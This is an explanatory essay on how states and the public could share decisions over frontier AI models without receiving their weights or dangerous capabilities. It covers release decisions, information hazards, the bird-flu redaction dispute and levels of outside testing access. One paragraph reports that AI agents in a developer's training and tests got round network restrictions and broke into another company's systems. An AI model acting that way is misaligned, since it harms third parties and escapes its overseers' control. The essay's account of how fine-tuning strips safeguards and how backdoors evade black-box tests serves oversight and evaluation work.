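# Sharing decisions over frontier AI without sharing dangerous capabilities

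## What does it mean to have a say over AI without holding the technology?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A small number of firms, mostly in the United States and China, make these models. Because the models affect people everywhere, many proposals would give other states and the public a say in how the firms build, test and release them. The usual objection is that a real say would require handing over the technology, or enough knowledge of it to do harm.

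In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, decided to release Astra, a new model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the company's reasoning. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to cross this threshold. It delayed parts of the work for several weeks, strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and went ahead, at first opening the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. The post names no outside body whose consent OpenAI needed.

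A state that had no hand in building Astra could probably have added little on the writing of exploits, but the release decision also depended on things that OpenAI is in no special position to know. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and there are other safeguards behind those refusals. Whether these protections are good enough depends partly on who suffers when they fail, and on practical details such as how quickly a health ministry can patch its hospitals' software, which the ministry knows and OpenAI does not. A state might also have asked for a later release date, or for its own defenders to be among the early testers, without needing a copy of the model.

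### Weights and training methods

A model's weights are the numbers that result from its training. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Training methods are the data, algorithms and procedures the developer used to produce those numbers. Someone who has the methods and can pay for the computing power can make another model.

Ordinary users have neither a say over a frontier model nor a copy of it. They type into a website, or connect their own software through an API (a channel by which one program calls another), and the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can watch the requests, refuse some of them, change the filters or shut the service down. It loses most of this control if it publishes the weights. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), outsiders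 can then run the model on their own infrastructure, and the developer's filters may not come with the copy. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it, and the developer cannot recall the copies or shut them down remotely.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, distinguished between offering a model online and publishing its weights in its December 2026 release policy. The policy has three tiers, Inc. Russia reported. If a model trails the best open models in a given area of risk, DeepSeek may publish it after the standard checks. If it matches the best open models but trails the leading closed ones, publication requires a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it matches the leading closed models in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety or else delay the release, substitute another model or reduce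 some of the model's abilities. According to Exame, approval to offer a model on the website does not cover publishing its weights, and DeepSeek plans to test models intended for download without its online service's protections, because anyone who downloads a model could run it that way.

Giving every state a copy of the weights would prevent states from governing the model jointly, even though it looks like the most generous way to share power. Each holder could decide for itself how to use its copy, and no vote or order could restrict the model or switch it off. Joint decisions are possible only while some party still controls the model and the others can hold that party to what was decided.

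### Benefits, access and decision rights

Calls to "share AI" can mean different things. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. It lists three ways to do this: sharing the resources for development, such as computing power and data; widening access to AI systems; and passing on part of the financial proceeds. The paper thus treats access to AI systems as one kind of benefit. When the question is control, it helps to distinguish between access, benefits and decision rights. A decision right is a recognised power to shape a decision, ranging from a right to be consulted to the power to stop a system.

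People can benefit from an AI model without being able to use it or having a say over it. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (NDTV) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes. A Firefox user in Nairobi who installs one of these fixes benefits from the model, but she cannot use it because OpenAI admits only approved customers, and nobody asked her whether it should exist.

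Cisco's security team is among the early users of GPT-6 Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, but being a customer gives it no vote on who else gets the model. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that are short of money. An agency could get cheap use of a very powerful tool through that programme without gaining any more influence over it.

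A party can also have a decision right without access, though the example has to be hypothetical. Suppose a small state held a binding vote on the release of GPT-6 Cyber, voted no, and the release was blocked. The state would have no access to the model and would forgo any fixes it might have produced, but would still have had more influence over the model than Cisco has.

Researchers on institutions make a similar distinction. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new global bodies, treats enforcing standards and distributing benefits or access as separate models, though it allows that one body might do both. Dennis and colleagues list the representation of poorer countries in AI governance as a separate step. They also give reasons not to accept access as a substitute for a say: most countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems while having little influence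 over how they are developed, and a powerful state can use the promise of benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A state with more access may therefore find it harder to object.

### A scale of decision rights

Decision rights differ in strength. Five steps cover most of the proposals, and Astra's release shows what each would have been worth.

| Right | What its holder could have done | What remained out of reach |
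|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn of the decision and the reasons for it | Any effect on the decision |
| Being consulted | Give a view before OpenAI decided | Making OpenAI follow that view |
| Voting | Cast a vote that counted towards the result | Winning alone |
| Vetoing | Block the release alone | Ending a release already under way |
| Stopping | Order the running model out of service | Copies of the weights in other hands |

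This ranking of ways to have a say is approximate. One vote among about 190 may give less influence than a consultation that the developer takes seriously, and a veto lets its holder block a plan but not propose a better one.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation in city planning on eight rungs, by how much power it gives residents. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods, and had seen a good deal of participation that achieved nothing. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials put residents on committees to educate them or collect their signatures. Arnstein did not regard these as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. The top three are partnership, in which residents bargain with officials; delegated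 power, in which they hold most of the seats; and citizen control, in which they run the programme.

She called the middle rungs tokenism. She thought informing people could be the most important first step, but it was token if officials stopped there. Residents could hear and be heard, but they could not make the powerful heed them. Under placation, residents typically got a few seats on a board and a right to advise, while officials kept the right to decide. By that standard, even a good briefing on the eve of Astra's launch leaves a state on the third rung.

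A vote can fall on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder. It counts as placation when it comes with only a few seats that the majority can always outvote, and as delegated power when it comes with a clear majority of seats. A veto can make up for a shortage of seats. In Philadelphia, residents held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, but no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated any differences. Under federal law, the council still made the final decision.

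Arnstein acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs, that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that her scheme left out the obstacles to real participation, including gaps in what the powerless know. That last omission matters a good deal for AI because, unlike with a housing plan, there can be safety reasons to keep details from the people affected.

### Who decides now

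Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that private firms settle many of the most consequential questions about frontier AI: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI committed to working with governments, safety institutes and civil society on models like Astra, which is consultation at most on the scale above. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further and asks governments to strengthen public bodies that can evaluate models before release, though evaluating a model does not give a public body the right to block its release.

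The governments that host the developers have exercised more control. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI that month limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic had already taken two models offline, including Claude Mythos 5, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. This control is close to a power to stop, and a government does not need a copy of the weights to approve a customer list. By August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*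 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. The benchmarking process is classified, Chesterman notes, so other countries do not reach even the lowest step of the scale on that point.

China is moving in the same direction. Its Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and models it deems "world-leading" could face limits on deployment abroad. The proposal is still a draft, but Ding and Anderson found in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI were already releasing models with reduced offensive abilities, and that Alibaba was withholding the weights of its latest flagship model.

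Regulators of large markets can also influence AI by setting conditions for doing business there. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is Chesterman's leading example of binding law in a field where most international commitments are not binding. Such rules can also affect other jurisdictions, which scholars call the "Brussels Effect". However, a regulator can keep a model out of its own territory but cannot necessarily prevent its release elsewhere, and small markets give their regulators little influence. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven states, all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, that were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred others that were party to none.

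### The objection

The objection to giving some of those hundred states a vote is that nobody can responsibly vote on a system they do not understand, and that understanding a frontier model well enough to judge it means knowing things that would help to build or misuse one. In Astra's case, part of OpenAI's evidence for the "Critical" rating was a working chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. A government that distrusts OpenAI and asks for proof is in effect asking to see the attack. Sharing it with 190 governments would probably lead to a leak, but if none of them see it, they have to vote on OpenAI's word. Even writers who favour international oversight concede part of this objection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let regulators refuse to authorise a release, and expects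 that independent testers will need structured access, meaning use of the model through a channel that the developer controls, "and perhaps the weights themselves".

Arnstein recorded what can happen when people have a vote but lack the knowledge to use it well. Elected residents in Providence, Rhode Island, spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city proposed four for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives raised this, an official replied at length about costs per square foot. Most residents could not follow him, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that the budget allowed a fairer division.

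The opposing claim is that most decisions require conclusions about a model's risks, not instructions for reproducing its dangerous capabilities. To vote on Astra, a government needs to know that the model can break into well-defended systems, how often the safeguards fail, how sure the testers are, and how much harm a mistake would do. It does not need the exploit chain, and OpenAI published findings of this kind while withholding the exploits. Monitoring can work in a similar way. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

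The Providence case can also support this side. The residents there needed someone they trusted to tell them that other layouts were affordable, which did not require them to master land costs themselves. Philadelphia's residents had such people because they had won a contract worth more than $20,000 a month and spent part of it on their own planners and technicians.

How well the reply works depends on what the disagreement is about. A government that accepts OpenAI's findings but thinks the risk is too high can vote on the conclusions alone, because the disagreement is about how much danger to tolerate. A government that doubts the findings, however, gets little from a summary OpenAI wrote. When GPT-6 Cyber came out, IBTimes Australia cautioned that independent verification of the company's results was still limited. The value of a doubting government's vote therefore depends largely on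 whether someone it trusts can examine the evidence without passing it on. If nobody can, the vote may be a formality that cannot change the outcome.

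## What does a decision-maker need to know, and what is dangerous to tell?

Different decisions about the same model require different information. A vote on Astra's release would have depended on how well its safeguards held, while an order to shut it down a month later would have depended on what had just gone wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes governance information from capability information. Governance information covers who decides, on what evidence, under which rules and with what result. Capability information helps its holder build, copy or misuse a dangerous system.

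Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory keep a record of every consequential decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would read a summary that named the person responsible and showed whether anyone had objected. The laboratory could withhold some of the content for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide the record's existence. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a laboratory could publish this much without helping its competitors, though they concede that the theory behind the scheme does not show that it will work.

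Test results fall between the two categories. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra's refusals helps a voter judge the safeguards. A breakdown by type of trick would also show an attacker which tricks to try. An item can become capability information as it gains detail, so the table below assumes roughly the level of detail each decision needs.

### Five decisions

| Decision | What the decider needs to know | Capability information involved |
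|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk threshold | Kinds and size of harm; who would suffer it; what people can already do with existing tools; the benefits at stake | Normally none |
| Permitting a training run | Planned computing power; expected abilities; unresolved problems with the previous model; how secure the weights will be; who can stop the run | Training data, algorithms and code; weak points in the developer's security. The decider can usually do without them |
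| Permitting a release | Test results and their error rates; how often safeguards fail; whether the weights will be public; how ready defenders are | Working attacks, successful ways round the safeguards, hazardous test questions. These matter mainly when someone disputes the results |
| Certifying compliance | What the rule requires; what the developer did; who checked, and who paid them | Raw test logs and access to the model. The inspector may need them; readers of the certificate do not |
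| Ordering a halt | What happened and when; whether it is still going on; who is in danger; who can stop the system, and at what cost | The method of attack. The engineers containing it need this; the official giving the order may not |

A threshold is mostly a judgment about how much danger to accept. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a joint statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, describes even release decisions as "value judgments" because they depend on the deciders' tolerance for risk and uncertainty. It also calls for deciders to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. A government can make that comparison without learning how to misuse the model or the search engine.

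Nobody can test a model before it exists, so permission for a training run has to rest on forecasts and the previous model's record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish in advance which checks they must finish before the next big step. They call problems that a developer carries forward without properly assessing them "review debt". A regulator can ask about that debt without seeing the training recipe, which a rival would most like to have. If the recipe itself is the concern, the regulator may only need to ask a narrow question, such as whether the developer removed hazardous biology from the training data and who verified it.

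For certification, European and Californian rules already give inspectors and the public different amounts of information. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send its AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

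A halt has to come quickly, which limits how much anyone can read beforehand. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the report includes a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report can include all of this without explaining how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after considering the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public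 records law. Neither law firm lists a foreign government among the recipients.

More detail does not guarantee a faster halt. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had full access but lacked an explanation of what they were seeing. They had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

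### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He lists many types, but data, idea and attention hazards matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The exploit chain in OpenAI's evidence on Astra is a data hazard, and a file of weights would be too. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning about the most potent ones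 shortens the search.

Merely disclosing that a capability exists can be dangerous. Before the first nuclear explosion, a government considering building a bomb had to allow for the chance that the effort would fail. The explosion removed most of that doubt. Similarly, disclosing that an AI model can break out of a hardened browser shows rival developers that the goal is reachable, and shows criminals what to look for in the next model they can get hold of.

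Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published figures that suggest how much a hint can reduce the cost of finding software flaws. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe running it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and finding a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The runs cost under $20,000 in total. The one that found the flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only with full hindsight. Someone who knew which part of the program to examine would have had much of that hindsight. For another flaw, which nobody had yet fixed, Carlini and colleagues withheld even the name of the affected program.

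Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if an international body vetoed a model because of what it could do to power grids, the announcement could alert attackers to that possibility. This risk is a reason to word and time announcements carefully, but a fairly weak reason to deny anyone a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' hacking skills themselves, so a voter told only the verdict would have learned nothing that attackers could not read.

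Some of Bostrom's information hazards threaten the holder of the information rather than the public, such as the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property. SB 53 allows redactions on this ground as well as for public safety, so a reader who finds a passage missing needs at least to know which ground applies. A developer's commercial loss is a much weaker reason than public safety for withholding information from a government. Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of disclosure, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

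### One release decision at three levels of disclosure

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. It did not release the model to the public. Suppose a government could have voted on that decision in April 2026.

With the verdict alone, it would have learned that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic thought a general release unsafe. It could have considered whether the decision fitted Anthropic's stated policies and whether it shared Anthropic's caution, but it could not have checked whether the finding was true.

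The decision-maker could have checked much more with the test design and error rates. The researchers put each program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in plain words to find a security flaw, and had another copy of the model filter out trivial reports. In one comparison, on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts. A technical adviser could see from the design that the tests focused on memory-handling errors, partly because these are easy to verify. The adviser could also point out that finding a flaw in source code is different from breaking into a defended network.

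The error rates are informative too. In April, professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, covers checks on 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms, which did most of the checking, found that 90.6% of the flaws were real but only 62.4% deserved a rating of high or critical. The two samples measure slightly different things, but a voter who had relied on the 89% would have had reason by May to trust the model's ratings less. A voter who had seen only the verdict would not have known there was anything to revise.

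In the AI Now Institute's *Safety First Puts Anthropic Ahead in Game of AI Spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer formerly at OpenAI and now the institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic had provided no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. The May figures include a false-positive rate of about 9% for one sample, but no side-by-side test against conventional tools and no estimate of how many flaws the model missed.

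Publishing a test design carries some risk because it also describes a method others could use. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that releasing more information about a powerful model, such as its internal reasoning, might make the model easier to trick. Anthropic's method was barely more than a plain request, so describing it probably revealed little beyond the fact that it worked.

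With the full evidence, the government's own staff could have run the exploits on test machines. They would also have held a stock of attacks on software in daily use, since over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of various flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from it, and any change to the document produces a different string. Anthropic promised to publish each document at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Readers can then compute the document's hash to confirm that Anthropic held the same document in April. This makes it harder for Anthropic to invent or improve its evidence later, but a government voting in April would have had to decide before reading any of the documents.

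### The bird flu papers

A dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012 tested the idea of publishing a finding while withholding the details. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had written papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Both teams had made modified viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

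The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers before publication. The board advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced this advice on 20 December 2011, and on 31 January 2012 the board's members wrote that their decision had been unanimous. The advice was not binding, but the US health department agreed with it and passed it to the authors and journals. The government also began working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

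For some decisions the general conclusion was enough. On 20 January the authors and other H5N1 researchers suspended experiments of this kind for 60 days. The US agencies that funded or conducted such work joined the pause, which they could do without a list of mutations.

Laboratories that monitor bird flu, however, could use the specific mutations to look for dangerous changes in the viruses they collected. The countries where H5N1 circulated also had a claim to this information. Under a framework that all World Health Organization (WHO) members had adopted in 2011, countries were to share their virus samples and receive a share of the benefits. On 30 December the WHO warned that the new research must not undermine that agreement.

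The WHO invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including people directly involved in the work and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security, and agreed that redaction was "not viable" in this case. Some participants said the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. No one could quickly set up a channel for sharing the missing details either, because someone would have had to decide who qualified, operate it under many countries' laws and keep the contents confidential among scattered recipients. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public, and wanted the pause to continue in the meantime.

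The US board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, with a classified briefing on the agenda. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. On 20 April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. The Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, and Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* had pointed out that export controls might also affect publication.

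The board's first advice may still have been right, because by the time it reversed itself, both papers had been revised and it had new unpublished data on the virus. Redaction was never fully tried, because the channel it depended on did not exist. In March the board urged the government to build one quickly, since it expected further findings that only some researchers and health officials should see.

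The case suggests that redaction works badly when experts can reconstruct the missing details and when people in many countries need those details to act. Votes on AI releases are easier in one respect, because the voters do not need an exploit and a developer can send it privately to the people who must fix the flaw. But the OpenBSD figures suggest that outsiders with a similar model might rediscover some flaws cheaply.

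### When the dangerous detail is the evidence

The board's 12–6 split points to a harder problem, because an outsider who wanted to know which side was right would have had to study the details that the minority wanted to keep unpublished. The majority concluded that the mutations in the manuscript did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the data were not "immediately enabling". The minority concluded that they did appear to, and that publication could help someone misuse the research in the near term. Even after studying the details, an outsider might not have been able to tell who was right, since 18 experts had read the same manuscript and disagreed.

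The claims about Mythos Preview raise the same difficulty. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that withholding details makes some of their claims hard to verify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*, Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Bloomberg that the model's significance was hard to assess without more hands-on testing. Khlaaf argued that the restricted release helped Anthropic's image as a safety-minded company while preventing experts from checking its claims.

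Governments could require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This helps when a developer claims that its model is safe and others doubt it, because the evidence is largely test designs, failure rates and how hard the testers tried, and a government can read most of that. It helps much less when a developer claims that its model is dangerous and others suspect exaggeration. The most direct proof is then a working attack, which is dangerous to share. A government may suspect that the developer is raising the alarm to keep a useful tool in a few companies' hands, but it cannot test that suspicion from a summary. Blocking the release would not help either, since the developer has already chosen to withhold the model.

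Delaying disclosure can help with software, because a flaw is much less dangerous once users have installed a fix. It would have helped less with the bird flu papers, because protecting a population from a new virus is harder than patching software. If a government cannot wait, someone it trusts has to see the evidence in confidence. The WHO arranged for 22 people to read the two papers this way, with representatives of affected countries present. For a frontier model, the readers would probably also need confidential testing of the model itself.

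## How can outsiders examine a model they never receive?

A tester can examine a model without a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and the tester sends in questions, or sometimes programs, and gets back the results. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. The paper is mainly about how developers should release models to users, but outside testing of closed models now mostly works the same way.

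Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Information about a dangerous technology is hard to share in part, because the recipient usually knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't get replies from the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. A developer can be more selective when it offers a model as a tool, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, an early language model that approved users could reach only through an API.

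Letting outsiders examine a model without receiving it requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. The simplest control of this second kind is keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

Researchers can learn rather little about a model through an API built for customers. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of his argument, suggests giving them special logins with deeper access, letting them study versions of the model saved during training, and running code that they submit, much as some analysts study health records without seeing them. It also points out that the developer could delegate decisions about access to a neutral third party, or a government could set the rules. Structured access therefore settles where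 the weights are kept but not who controls access to the model, which was OpenAI in the case of GPT-3.

Outside testing has grown a good deal since then. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency is now testing two of the most capable American models, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts and found no widely accepted account of which tests need which kind of access.

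Testers are often short of time too. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

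### What each level of access can find

Researchers usually describe access by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see.

| Access | What the tester can do | What it can find | What it may miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the outputs | Abilities that appear when someone asks for them; many weaknesses in the safeguards | Rare failures, hidden triggers, suppressed abilities | Little about the model's design, but the tester's questions if the developer can read them |
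| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, or train the model further on chosen data | Rare outputs; abilities that safety training has covered up | Problems that show only in the full internal activity | Clues to the model's size and design; ways to remove its safeguards |
| White-box | Examine and alter the weights and all internal activity | Weaknesses that no practical number of questions would uncover | Whatever current methods cannot interpret | Potentially the whole model |

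The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is not standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, as a white-box method. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access.

Black-box testing is good at showing that a danger exists. For example, a tester can show that a model is able to write exploits by getting it to write one that works. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access the use of a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and has its filters switched off. Access to this version is important because a tester who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability.

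Black-box testing is much weaker evidence that a danger is absent. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who asks a thousand times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with millions of users might produce it every day. Casper and colleagues argue that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

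Grey-box access helps testers assess rare outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a tester who can see those probabilities can often estimate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce one. Researchers have also used these probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, so sharing them discloses more than the model's behavior. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's safety measures suppress. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid those measures. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may therefore still be able to, which matters if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

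A tester with white-box access can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that break the safeguards. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, and a person typing questions would almost never find them. The tester can also study activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but can't try every conversation. If a white-box tester finds that nothing in the activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

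Later work has mostly supported deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that testers need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when deeper access is necessary.

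The kind of access outsiders need probably depends on what is in dispute. When critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, black-box access would have largely settled the matter, because they could have tested the model on software they chose. A claim that a model is safe enough to release is harder to check with black-box access, so a government that must vote on such a claim has more reason to want grey-box or white-box testing. The developer also has more reason to resist it.

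Developers can give testers deeper access while limiting what it exposes. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The tester submits the analysis and the developer's machines run it. However, the tester could reconstruct the weights from some results that look innocent, so somebody has to review the requests. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a request and having the objection adjudicated. Alternatively, testers can work in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities in person.

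Testers also benefit from information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as what it removed from the training data and what its own tests found. Even a very limited disclosure can help. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR, an American non-profit that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could use that to interpret its own work, although it still had to take OpenAI's word for it.

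### Running private questions on private weights

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. A question that elicits instructions for a weapon may itself be hazardous, and questions lose much of their value as a test once the developer has seen them. When a tester uses an ordinary API, the developer's machines receive the questions in readable form. The questions may later end up in training data, even unintentionally, and the next model will then score better without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

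*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, which arises when each side requires something that the other wants to keep private. Testing involves running the model on the tester's questions, so under the usual arrangements either the tester receives the weights or the model's owner receives the questions. Contracts can forbid the recipient to keep or reuse them, but the other side cannot easily check that the recipient has complied.
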